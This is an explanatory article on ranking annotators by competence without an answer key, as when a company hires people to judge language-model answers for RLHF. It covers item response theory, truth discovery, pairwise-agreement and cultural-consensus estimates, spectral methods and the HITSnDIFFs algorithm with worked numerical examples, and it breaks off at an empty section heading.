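# Ranking and selecting expert annotators without an answer key: spectral and item-response methods

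## The problem of ranking annotators without an answer key

Ability discovery is the task of ranking people by competence from their answers, without an answer key. Its methods come from educational testing, anthropology and web page ranking. The problem has recently come up in AI training too, where companies pay people to judge the output of language models.

Suppose a company wants people to judge AI answers in veterinary toxicology, and a hundred people apply for twenty places. Companies usually screen applicants by scoring them against gold labels, which are answers the company already knows. This company has none, and it would need the experts it is looking for to write them. It can still give all the applicants the same sixty multiple-choice questions and study the 6,000 answers. *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016) gives two reasons why a key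 may be missing: the truth is expensive to obtain, or there is no truth to obtain. The toxicology example is the first case. That case is easier, and most of the mathematics assumes it.

The choice of annotators matters because their judgments shape the model being trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. These comparisons train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, fitted so that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + exp(-(r₁ - r₂))). The developers then train the language model towards answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. One example in the survey is the question of who is president of South Africa. One model answered Jacob Zuma,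 another answered Cyril Ramaphosa with a caution that its information might be out of date, and the annotator preferred the second. Someone who did not follow South African politics might well have chosen the shorter, more confident answer. The standard fitting formula averages over comparisons without accounting for who made them, so that mistake would have counted as much as an expert's correct choice.

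Some training methods include a term for annotator expertise. *REALM* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models on noisy labels, learns one expertise score per annotator along with the model and uses no gold labels. In pools of five and ten annotators with graded expertise, the rank correlation between learned and true expertise (1 means an identical order) stayed between 0.82 and 1.00. The scores were less exact at the bottom of the scale, where annotators with a true expertise of 0.1 received scores from 0.00 to 0.26.

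An annotator is a person or model that answers items, also called a user, worker, labeller or rater in the literature. An item is a question or labelling task with a set of options. The response matrix has a row for each annotator and a column for each option of each item, with a 1 where the annotator chose that option and a 0 elsewhere. If the 100 toxicology applicants each answered 60 questions with four options, the matrix would have 100 rows and 240 columns, with sixty 1s in every row. Ability, written θ, is a single hidden number per annotator that governs how likely they are to choose the better option. Using a single number is a strong assumption, because it can't properly describe an applicant who is excellent on plant poisons and hopeless on pesticides. *HITSnDIFFs* (Chen, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "ability discovery" for ranking annotators by ability from the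 response matrix alone.

### What a key would settle

Even with an answer key, counting right answers might not settle how to rank annotators. Stemler and Naples (2021), in *Rasch Measurement v. Item Response Theory*, describe two test-takers with four right answers each. One got items 1, 4, 5 and 7 right, and the other got items 1, 2, 6 and 8. Whether they know equally much depends on what the items are like, which the count doesn't reflect.

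Item response theory (IRT) is the family of statistical models, long in use in educational testing, that gives the chance of an answer from the annotator's ability and the properties of the item. Its three standard curves build on one another. The one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model, has only a difficulty b for each item:

P = 1/(1 + exp(-(θ - b)))

An annotator whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of being right, and a harder item shifts the whole curve to the right. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance rises around that point:

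P = 1/(1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor c, the chance of success that remains for somebody who knows nothing:

P = c + (1 - c)/(1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

For example, items might have difficulty b = 0, with one fairly able annotator at θ = 1 and one weak annotator at θ = -1.

| Item | P for θ = 1 | P for θ = -1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, no guessing | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| a = 3, no guessing | 0.95 | 0.05 |
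| a = 1, c = 0.25 (four options) | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| a = 1, c = 0.5 (two options) | 0.87 | 0.63 |

The steep item separates the two annotators almost completely. Guessing narrows the gap because it raises the weak annotator's chance of a correct answer more than the strong one's. The gap falls from 0.46 without guessing to 0.35 with four options and 0.23 with two. A preference comparison has two options, so on this model it distinguishes annotators rather poorly, and an organiser would need a good many comparisons.

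If the Rasch model holds and everyone answers the same items, the number of correct answers contains all the information the responses give about ability, and differences in item difficulty don't distort the ranking. They do distort it when annotators answer different items, because getting forty of sixty hard questions right may well indicate more ability than getting forty-five of sixty easy ones right.

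Even when annotators answer the same items, counting correct answers can misrank them because items differ in discrimination. Under the two-parameter model, the estimate of an annotator's ability θ depends on their answers only through the sum of the discriminations of the items they got right. One right answer on an item with discrimination a = 3 therefore counts for more than two right answers on items with a = 1. If the model also includes a guessing floor, the weight of a right answer depends on difficulty too, since a weak annotator who gets a very hard item right probably got lucky.

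The richer model does not necessarily give the fairer ranking. In a simulation by Stemler and Naples, a person's ability estimate varied substantially with who else took the test when the model included discrimination, but stayed stable under the Rasch model. For a company hiring from one batch of applicants, this means that a person's score could depend on who else applied.

Chance also affects rankings. An annotator with a long-run accuracy of 73 per cent will match or outscore one with an accuracy of 80 per cent on about one in five 60-item tests.

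Chen and colleagues tested HITSnDIFFs, their method for ranking annotators from an eigenvector, on simulated data, where they knew every annotator's true ability. They compared it with a method that had the complete answer key and ranked annotators by the number of right answers. HITSnDIFFs sometimes did better without the key, presumably in part because a count of right answers ignores which wrong option people chose, and some wrong options are much closer to the truth than others.

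### Truth discovery as the dual problem

Computer scientists have put most of their effort into the related problem of truth discovery, which is inferring the correct answer to each item from conflicting responses. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) states the openly circular principle behind nearly all truth discovery methods: a source that often provides true information is rated highly reliable, and information counts as true when reliable sources support it.

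The connection to ability discovery has an exact form for yes-no questions, which Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, set out for researchers who interview members of a culture not their own. Such a researcher can write sensible questions but cannot know the culturally correct answers. Let X be the table of responses, Z the answer key and Y the table of who was right on what, all in 0s and 1s. Then

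Y = XZ + (1 - X)(1 - Z)

for every annotator and item, which is a formal way of writing that you are right when your response matches the key. The same equation holds with the letters in any other order, so any two of the three fix the third. With X and Z you can grade the test. With X and Y you can reconstruct the key, because if Ana answered "yes" to item 5 and was right, the answer to item 5 is yes. Without a key, all anybody has is X.

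Ranking the annotators and finding the correct answers are dual problems, in the sense that solving either one makes the other much easier but does not fully solve it. A perfect key yields Y, a table of right and wrong answers, but ranking annotators from that table still involves all the difficulties of counting. A perfect ranking shows whose answers deserve more weight, but the best annotators still disagree on some items. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, therefore estimated each informant's competence and the correct answers at the same time.

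Many methods estimate the answers and the annotators' reliability in a loop. They start by giving all annotators equal weight and take a weighted vote on every item. Then they score the annotators against the result, use the scores as new weights, and repeat until the results barely change. Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with three sources that report the birthplaces of six politicians.

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
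|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

In the survey's illustration, three sources give birthplaces for Obama and Gandhi. Two of them say Obama was born in Kenya, so a majority vote picks Kenya. All three disagree about Gandhi, so the vote has to break the tie at random. Truth discovery picks Hawaii and Porbandar, the correct answers, which only source 2 gave.

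Six politicians are too few to support that result. Sources 2 and 3 agree on Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt. Source 1 agrees with source 2 on Washington and with source 3 on Obama, and there are no other agreements. If we swap the labels of sources 2 and 3 and also swap the Washington and Obama rows, the pattern of agreement stays the same. A method that starts by treating the sources alike can therefore rank source 2 above source 3 only because of how it happens to be initialized. For Hawaii to win the vote, source 2 would need more weight than the other two together, and the evidence for this would have to come from more items or from prior knowledge about the sources. The table does support the weaker conclusion that source 1 agrees with the others least often.

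### Eigenvectors

The same table can serve to explain eigenvectors, from which the spectral methods read their rankings. Count how many answers each pair of sources has in common, and count each source as sharing all six answers with itself:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Source 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Source 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Every source starts with a score of 1. Each answer's score is the sum of the scores of the sources that gave it, and each source's new score is the sum of its answers' scores. The new scores are 8, 10 and 10. These two steps are the same as multiplying the list of starting scores by the matrix above. The first row gives source 1 a score of 6 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 8, and the other rows give the other scores in the same way.

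As the multiplication is repeated, the proportions between the scores settle. Source 1's score is 0.80 times each of the other two after the first round, then 0.69, 0.64 and 0.60, and it settles at 0.56. After that, each multiplication makes every score 9.56 times larger and leaves the proportions unchanged. A pattern of scores that a matrix only scales is an eigenvector of that matrix, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Repeated multiplication leads to the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue from almost any starting point, because the matrix scales that pattern more than any other, and the rest eventually become negligible by comparison.

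This back-and-forth collection of scores is the HITS algorithm, which was designed to rank web pages and which several truth discovery methods build on. Sources 2 and 3 end with equal scores because their positions in the table are symmetric.

If you remove the leading eigenvector's component from the scores and keep multiplying by the matrix, the scores converge to the second eigenvector, which here is -3.56 for source 1 and 1 for each of the others. The leading eigenvector gives every source a positive score, while the second separates source 1 from the other two. HITSnDIFFs takes its ranking from the second eigenvector of a different matrix.

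Multiplying all the entries of such a contrast by -1 gives an equally valid eigenvector that reverses the ranking. The matrix doesn't determine which end of the ranking has the competent annotators.

Batchelder and Romney found the same ambiguity in their statistical model, which describes each informant by two rates, the chance of a "yes" when yes is correct and the chance of a "yes" when it is not. Reversing every answer in the key and exchanging each informant's two rates leaves the model's fit to the responses unchanged. Batchelder and Romney advise choosing the version in which most informants say "yes" more often when yes is correct than when it is not. For the toxicology applicants, this means assuming that most of them do better than chance. The company needs evidence for that assumption from outside the sixty questions, such as the applicants' degrees.

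## Estimating competence from how often pairs of annotators agree

Two people who know the answers to a set of yes-no questions will give the same responses, while two people who guess will agree on about half of them. How often two people agree is therefore evidence of how much they both know, and you can compute their agreement rate without an answer key.

Suppose annotator i has the same accuracy pᵢ whichever option is correct. Suppose also that errors are conditionally independent, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one annotator's error says nothing about another's. With two options there is only one way to be wrong, so a pair agrees when both are right or both are wrong:

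P(agree) = pᵢpⱼ + (1 - pᵢ)(1 - pⱼ)

The formula gets simpler with v = 2p - 1, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0, perfection scores 1 and constant error scores -1. Substituting p = (1 + v)/2 gives

P(agree) = (1 + vᵢvⱼ)/2

Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product vᵢvⱼ, the pair's excess agreement. One pair isn't enough to determine vᵢ and vⱼ separately. For example, an agreement rate of 74 per cent gives a product of 0.48, which fits two annotators with accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent, but also two with accuracies of 100 and 74 per cent.

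A third person settles it. Say Ana and Ben agree on 74 per cent of the items, Ana and Carla on 58 per cent, and Ben and Carla on 56 per cent. The excess agreements are

v₁v₂ = 0.48, v₁v₃ = 0.16, v₂v₃ = 0.12

Multiply the two products that involve Ana and divide by the one that doesn't. Ben's and Carla's scores cancel:

v₁² = (v₁v₂)(v₁v₃)/(v₂v₃) = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

So v₁ is 0.8, and dividing the other products by v₁ gives v₂ = 0.6 and v₃ = 0.2. Ana is therefore 90 per cent accurate, Ben 80 per cent and Carla 60 per cent.

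But the square root of 0.64 could also be -0.8. In that case v₂ is -0.6 and v₃ is -0.2, and the accuracies are 10, 20 and 40 per cent. Both sets of accuracies produce the same agreement rates, even though Ana is the best annotator in the first and the worst in the second.

The formula is also unreliable on short tests. On 60 items Ben and Carla would agree about 34 times on average, but 31 times would not be unusual. If the three pairs agreed on 44, 35 and 31 items, the formula would give Ana an accuracy of 126 per cent, because it divides by Ben and Carla's excess agreement, which is only 0.03. The formula works only if all three people differ from chance, because if Carla were purely guessing, it would in the long run divide zero by zero.

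### From three people to a crowd

A hundred applicants form 4,950 pairs, which is far more than you need to find a hundred unknown scores, so the noise in individual pairs can average out. The usual way to use all the pairs is to arrange the excess agreements in a square matrix. For Ana, Ben and Carla it would look like this:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
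| Ben | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Carla | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Each row is a multiple of the list (0.8, 0.6, 0.2), so the matrix has rank one. Multiplying the matrix by that list scales each of the list's entries by 1.04, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.04. All the other eigenvalues are zero. For a crowd of any size, the leading eigenvector is proportional to the annotators' v scores, so sorting its entries ranks the annotators.

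The data don't supply the diagonal, though. Each diagonal entry should be that person's v squared, but the observed value is always 1 because people agree with themselves on every item. Leaving the 1s in place gives a leading eigenvector with proportions 1, 0.98 and 0.50 for these three people, instead of the correct 1, 0.75 and 0.25. Ana still ranks first, but by a very small margin. The error is smaller with many annotators because the diagonal is a smaller share of the matrix.

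### Cultural consensus theory

Cultural consensus theory extends this algebra to questions with more than two options. Anthropologists use it to estimate how much informants know about their own culture. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder assume that informant i knows the answer to any question with probability Dᵢ, called competence, and otherwise guesses evenly among the L options. The chance of a right answer is Dᵢ + (1 - Dᵢ)/L. Somebody who knows 70 per cent of the answers on a five-option test will get 76 per cent right on average.

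Two informants both know the answer with probability DᵢDⱼ, and then they match. In all other cases at least one of them is guessing, and a guess matches the other person's response with probability 1/L. This gives

P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 - DᵢDⱼ)/L

and, solved for the product,

DᵢDⱼ = (L × P(match) - 1)/(L - 1)

With two options, the right-hand side is the excess agreement, and D is the same as v. With four options, informants who know 70 and 50 per cent of the answers match on 51 per cent of the items, and the correction converts this to 0.35, the product of their competences. The model doesn't allow negative competence, so it can't represent informants who firmly believe wrong answers.

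The researcher computes the match rate for each pair of annotators, corrects it for guessing, and finds the competences whose pairwise products best fit the corrected rates. The fit minimises squared errors and ignores the diagonal of the agreement matrix. Standard factor analysis software can do this. The competences are then used to weight the annotators' answers when reconstructing the key. For two-option questions, Batchelder and Romney derive the weight ln((1 + D)/(1 - D)), where D is the annotator's competence. This gives a weight of 2.94 for a competence of 0.9 and 0.41 for a competence of 0.2, so it takes eight of the weaker annotators to outvote one of the stronger.

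In the original test, 41 students in the student union at the University of California, Irvine, answered 40 true-false questions of general knowledge. Romney, Weller and Batchelder had the key, so they could compare the estimates from agreement with ordinary scores corrected for guessing, and the correlation was 0.93. The reconstructed key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. It was wrong on "Burton is the last name of the star of Spartacus", a false statement that most of the students believed. In two university exams the correlations were 0.98 (60 students, five options per question) and 0.89 (35 students, four options per question).

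They also ran the method on just four of the students, two strong and two weak:

| Student | Competence from agreement among the four | From agreement among all 41 | From the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 29 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Four people were enough to tell the strong students from the weak ones, but not to order the two strong students, who tied when scored against the answer key. The three-person formula does worse, giving competences of 0.99, 0.71 and 0.35 for students 5, 9 and 2.

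These results are good, but the researchers had picked questions from the middle of the difficulty range, which favours a model that assumes all items are equally hard.

Batchelder and Romney later simulated ten informants answering 50 two-option questions, with 100 runs for each of fifteen combinations of competence. The average estimates fell within 0.02 of the true values, but individual estimates varied much more. When half the informants had a competence of 0.7 and the other half 0.8, the standard deviations were 0.10 and 0.09, so an informant from the weaker half would outrank one from the stronger half roughly 23 per cent of the time. Scoring with an answer key would lower this only to about 22 per cent, by Batchelder and Romney's formula. Most of the uncertainty in the ranking therefore arises because the test is short, at least when informants behave exactly as the model assumes,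 as these simulated ones did.

A short test is more reliable when its questions have more possible answers. When Romney, Weller and Batchelder repeated the general knowledge test with fill-in-the-blank questions, one of these was about as reliable as five true-false questions.

### The spectral meta-learner

Match rates are misleading when people favour one answer when guessing. Two people who know nothing but say "yes" to 80 per cent of the questions will agree on 68 per cent of them, and correcting for guessing will give each an estimated competence of 0.6. Covariance avoids this problem because it measures whether two people say "yes" to the same questions more often than their overall rates of "yes" imply. For these two it is zero in the long run. Batchelder and Romney proved that the expected covariance is proportional to the product of the two people's competences, DᵢDⱼ, whatever their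 guessing biases.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, built their spectral meta-learner on covariance. They designed it for classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, but the algebra also applies to people who answer yes-no questions. Answers are coded as +1 and -1. The method uses balanced accuracy, π, instead of accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the annotator's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and their accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "no". If 90 per cent of the correct answers are "yes", an annotator who always says "yes" has an accuracy of 90 per cent but a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent.

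For two different annotators the covariance is

qᵢⱼ = (1 - b²)(2πᵢ - 1)(2πⱼ - 1)

where b is the share of items whose answer is "yes" minus the share whose answer is "no". The reasoning is short. Errors are conditionally independent, so the only thing that makes two annotators' responses rise and fall together is the true answer, which changes from item to item. When it goes from -1 to +1, annotator i's average response rises by 2(2πᵢ - 1), and 1 - b² is the variance of the true answer itself. If every item has the same answer, that variance is zero and the responses contain no ranking at all. A test of this kind therefore needs a mixture of both answers.

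The off-diagonal entries again form a rank-one pattern, and the estimation follows from it:

1. Compute the covariance of every pair of annotators.
2. Fill in the diagonal. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum, log|qᵢⱼ| = tᵢ + tⱼ, so the t values come from a set of linear equations, and the missing entry for annotator i is exp(2tᵢ).
3. Find the leading eigenvector, choose its sign so that most entries are positive, and sort the entries.
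4. To estimate the answers as well, take a vote on each item with the entries as weights.

Estimating the accuracies requires knowing b, but ranking the annotators doesn't, because b scales all the covariances equally. Parisi and colleagues tried four ways of estimating the eigenvector and got similar rankings from all of them, with slightly worse results when they left the diagonal uncorrected. *Active Semi-supervised Transfer Learning (ASTL) for Offline BCI Calibration* (2018), which uses the meta-learner to combine classifiers for brain-computer interfaces, still leaves the diagonal uncorrected, which is simpler.

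Parisi and colleagues first tested the ranking on 100 simulated classifiers answering 600 items, with balanced accuracies spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8. The method ranked the best classifier first at least 80 per cent of the time and in the top five more than 99 per cent of the time. Classifiers next to each other in accuracy differ by only about half a percentage point, which is less than the sampling error on 600 items, so "best" presumably means best on those particular items.

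They then ran 33 machine learning algorithms on 17 real datasets from medicine, finance and other fields, and mainly compared the accuracy of the combined answers. Where errors were close to independent, the leading eigenvalue made up more than 80 per cent of the total, and the ways of combining answers did about equally well. In a group of datasets where the typical algorithm was barely better than chance, the leading eigenvalue's share averaged 51 per cent and the second one's 15 per cent. Here the meta-learner had a clear advantage as a starting point for the loop that alternately estimates answers and reliability, whereas starting from a majority vote sometimes led to a poor solution. In two further datasets many algorithms made identical errors, which breaks the independence assumption, but the meta-learner was still at least as good a starting point. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller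 and Lawhern, 2024) later applied the method to preference comparisons.

### How much data a spectral method needs

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, worked out how many annotators and items are enough for this kind of method. Their simplest model gives each annotator a single accuracy and spreads the errors evenly over the wrong options. The method starts with the three-person formula. For each annotator, it picks the two others whose excess agreement with each other is strongest, whether positive or negative, to keep the denominator away from zero. It then improves the estimates with expectation-maximisation (EM), a version of the same loop that works with the probability of each possible answer.

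If there are enough annotators and items, then with probability 1 - δ the method gets every answer right, and each estimated accuracy lies within

2√(3 ln(6m/δ)/n)

of the true one, for m annotators and n items. For 100 annotators and a probability of 95 per cent, this margin is 1.37 on a 60-item test. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem promises nothing about a test that short. At 10,000 items the margin is 0.11. Bounds of this kind are usually pessimistic, and the Irvine students show that forty questions can be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't explain why.

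The formula needs three informative annotators, so the guarantee also depends heavily on the third-strongest. The number of items sufficient for the guarantee grows with the inverse sixth power of that annotator's distance from chance. On two-option items, if their accuracy is 70 per cent instead of 90, the distance halves and the sufficient number of items is 64 times larger. The annotators' average accuracy must also be above chance.

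Zhang and colleagues have a second version for annotators who confuse some answers more than others. It splits the crowd into three random groups, uses them in place of the three people, and estimates a table of confusions for each annotator. The guarantee requires far more items, and it fails if one group's average table does not distinguish between the possible answers.

On real data the spectral step alone did badly. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with two spectral methods that don't use EM, one by Ghosh and colleagues and one by Dalvi and colleagues. These are the percentages of wrong answers on the three datasets with two options:

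| Dataset | Majority vote | Ghosh | Dalvi | EM from majority vote | EM from spectral start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 24.1 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Textual entailment | 10.3 | 49.1 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Document quality | 34.9 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 30.0 | 29.8 |

The methods without EM lost to a plain majority vote in five of six comparisons. Missing responses can't explain the result on bird species, where all 39 annotators labelled all 108 items. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these methods rely on idealised assumptions that the data don't meet. EM did nearly as well from a majority vote as from the spectral start, so the spectral start added little accuracy on these datasets, and its main contribution was a proof. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016), however, presents an estimator that resembles Zhang and colleagues' first stage and, in theory,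 reaches the best possible error rate without EM. All these percentages measure how well the methods recover answers, and a method that does this poorly might still rank annotators tolerably well.

### What the agreement formula assumes

The formula assumes that each item has one correct answer for everybody. If so, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the others, as it was for the Irvine students (13.95 against 2.71 for the next), and this is the basis of a test of the assumption. The formula also assumes conditional independence, meaning that applicants' answers are independent given the correct answer. Applicants who copied from each other, or who learned the same mistake from the same textbook, agree on wrong answers, which raises their estimated competence.

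Choosing between a ranking and its mirror image requires assuming that the crowd is better than chance overall, and the exact form of that assumption can change the result. Suppose three annotators have an accuracy of 45 per cent and two have an accuracy of 95 per cent. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most annotators beat chance. That is false here, so their rule would rank the two experts last, with an estimated accuracy of 5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues assume only that the average accuracy beats chance. The average here is 65 per cent, so their rule ranks the annotators correctly.

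Having more answer options makes it easier to rule out the mirror-image solution. In Zhang and colleagues' simple model, the mirror image of an accuracy p is 2/k - p, where k is the number of options. With four options, the mirror image of 60 per cent would be -10 per cent, which is impossible, so even one annotator with that accuracy is enough to rule out the mirror image for the whole crowd. This depends on errors being spread evenly over the wrong options. A crowd that shares a misconception will agree on one wrong option, as the students did about Spartacus.

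The remaining assumption is that all questions are equally difficult, and *Culture as Consensus* concedes that real questions probably violate it often. Suppose everybody gets the easy half of the questions right and guesses between two options on the hard half. Each person's accuracy is 75 per cent. Any two people agree on all the easy questions and half the hard ones, which is also 75 per cent. The excess agreement is therefore 0.5, v is 0.71, and the formula gives an accuracy of 85 per cent for everyone. Varying difficulty inflates the estimates because people tend to succeed and fail on the same items. This breaks conditional independence, since one annotator's error makes it more likely that the item is hard and that others will get it wrong too. The Irvine estimates averaged 0.54, compared with 0.49 from the answer key, which is consistent with this inflation.

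If difficulty inflates everyone's score in the same proportion, the ranking doesn't change. Romney, Weller and Batchelder report that in simulations even fairly large differences in difficulty had little effect. But difficulty can also hide an expert. Suppose the crowd is joined by someone who gets 90 per cent of the hard questions right, and 95 per cent overall. Everyone else is guessing on the hard questions, so she agrees with each of them half the time, as another guesser would. All the agreement rates stay at 75 per cent, and the formula gives her the same 85 per cent as everybody else. Her knowledge affects the agreement rates only if a second such expert answers the same questions, in which case the two would agree on 91 per cent of the test.

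This is a serious weakness for selecting toxicologists, because the hard questions are the ones that should separate experts from the rest. Parisi and colleagues left item difficulty to future research, noting that items on which everyone agrees or everyone guesses don't help rank anyone. Batchelder and Romney proposed giving each item an easiness e that multiplies the odds of knowing its answer. An informant with a competence of 0.5 then has a 0.8 probability of knowing the answer to an item with e = 4, and a 0.2 probability for one with e = 1/4. *An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes* (Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder, 2014) describes later consensus models that estimate item difficulties and guessing biases along with the abilities and the answer key.

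## How HITSnDIFFs ranks annotators

HITSnDIFFs allows for items of unequal difficulty without estimating each item's difficulty. It looks for an order of annotators in which those who chose the same option are close together. Subhodeep Mitra presented the first version in his 2019 master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, and Chen and colleagues developed it further.

Suppose four applicants answer three toxicology questions. Option A is the best answer to each question and C the worst, but the company doesn't know that.

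| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | A | A | A |
| Eli | A | A | B |
| Farah | A | B | B |
| Gus | B | B | C |

These responses are consistent, which means you can assign each annotator an ability and each option a quality so that, on every item, a more able annotator never picks a worse option than a less able one. Chen and colleagues assume that no two annotators have the same ability and no two options of an item have the same quality.

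As a response matrix, the same data look like this:

| | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | 3A | 3B | 3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eli | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Farah | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 1s in every column form one unbroken block. A matrix whose rows you can arrange this way has the consecutive ones property, or C1P. Consistent responses always have this property. If Dana and Farah had chosen the same option and Eli, who ranks between them, had chosen a different one, Eli's option would have to be no better than Dana's and no worse than Farah's. The two options would then be equal in quality, which the assumption rules out. Responses with C1P are also always consistent, because if the annotators who chose each option form a block, the order of the blocks gives an order of the options.

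Ranking consistent annotators therefore only requires finding a row order that makes the 1s in each column consecutive. In the example, option 2A puts Dana next to Eli, 3B puts Eli next to Farah, and 2B puts Farah next to Gus, so the only possible orders are Dana, Eli, Farah, Gus and its reverse.

Real data almost never meet this standard. If Gus had guessed A on question 3, he would have to stand next to Dana as well as Farah, and the four would form a ring instead of a line. Chen and colleagues use the ideal case as a minimum requirement. A ranking method should get the order right when the responses are consistent and still produce a sensible order when they aren't.

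The property also doesn't establish what the line measures. Atkins, Boman and Hendrickson (1998), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Seriation and the Consecutive Ones Problem*, mention archaeological dating and DNA sequencing as uses of seriation, which means ordering things so that similar ones are close together. Pottery styles go in and out of fashion, so sites that share a style probably date from about the same time, and the line orders the sites by date. If the toxicologists' answers depended mainly on where they had trained, the line would arrange them by school.

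### The graded response model

Item response theory treats consistent responses as an extreme case of something more realistic. The graded response model, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, applies to items whose options run from worst to best. Number them from 0 for the worst to k - 1 for the best. The probability that an annotator of ability θ chooses option h or a better one is

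P\*ₕ = 1/(1 + exp(-a(θ - bₕ)))

and the probability of choosing exactly option h is P\*ₕ - P\*ₕ₊₁. The first of these probabilities is 1 for the worst option, since everybody chooses that or something better, and 0 beyond the best. Every other option has its own threshold bₕ, the thresholds rise with the quality of the option, and all the options of an item share one discrimination a.

For example, an item might have three options with thresholds at 0 and 1, and an annotator might have an ability of 0.5.

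| Discrimination | Worst option | Middle option | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| a = 5 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| a = 20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

As a grows without bound, each curve becomes a step, and an annotator whose ability lies between two thresholds always chooses the option for that interval. A better annotator therefore never chooses a worse option, so the responses are consistent. The limiting model reproduces all twelve answers if Dana, Eli, Farah and Gus have abilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the thresholds are 1.5 on question 1, 2.5 on question 2, and 1.5 and 3.5 on question 3.

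Question 2 is harder than question 1 here, since fewer people get it right, and this difference helps to order the four annotators. If all the questions were equally hard, they would only divide the annotators into a group above the threshold and a group below it. An ordering method therefore depends on differences in difficulty, which the agreement formulas treat as a disturbance.

Wrong answers also help rank annotators. An applicant who answered BBB would have no right answers, just like Gus, so scoring them against the answer key would produce a tie. The consecutive ones property places this applicant between Farah and Gus, because the better annotators Eli and Farah also chose B on question 3.

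### Averaging back and forth

The first part of the algorithm's name comes from HITS, a method for ranking web pages. Here, HITS sums scores back and forth between people and answers. For the four applicants, it settles at 1.00 for Eli, 0.89 for Farah, 0.84 for Dana and 0.26 for Gus. Dana comes third despite making no mistakes, because HITS gives higher scores to people who resemble the rest of the group, and the people in the middle of a line resemble the others most. Dana loses points on question 3, where only she chose the right answer.

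Chen and colleagues replace the sums with averages:

- an option's weight is the mean of the scores of the people who chose it;
- a person's score is the mean of the weights of the options they chose.

Carrying out both steps is the same as multiplying the list of scores by an update matrix U. To find the entry for two people, take the options they both chose, add up 1 divided by the number of people who chose each one, and divide the total by the number of items. Dana and Eli share option 1A, which three people chose, and option 2A, which two people chose, so their entry is (1/3 + 1/2)/3 = 5/18. Multiplied by 18 throughout, the matrix is:

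| | Dana | Eli | Farah | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 11 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Eli | 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Farah | 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Gus | 0 | 0 | 3 | 15 |

Start from arbitrary scores in the wrong order, say 0 for Dana, 3 for Eli, 1 for Farah and 2 for Gus. In the first round option 1A gets a weight of 1.33, the mean of 0, 3 and 1. Option 2A gets 1.5 and option 3A gets 0, so Dana's new score is (1.33 + 1.5 + 0)/3 = 0.94. Further rounds give:

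| | Dana | Eli | Farah | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| After 1 round | 0.94 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.83 |
| After 2 rounds | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.57 | 1.80 |
| After 3 rounds | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.53 | 1.76 |
| After 10 rounds | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.50 | 1.57 |

The scores all converge to 1.5. Each new score is an average of old ones, so the highest score can't rise and the lowest can't fall, and the gap between them closes as long as shared answers link everyone, directly or through others. Each row of U sums to 1, so multiplying a list of equal scores by U leaves it unchanged. That list is the leading eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 1, and it can't be used to rank annotators because it gives them all the same score.

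But the scores fall into the correct order by the second round and stay in it while they converge. This order comes from the second eigenvector of U. Any starting list of scores is a mixture of U's four eigenvectors. Each round leaves the part with equal scores unchanged and multiplies the other three parts by their eigenvalues, 0.83, 0.39 and 0.11. The second eigenvector's part, with eigenvalue 0.83, shrinks most slowly, so it accounts for nearly all the differences that remain after ten rounds.

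### Following the differences

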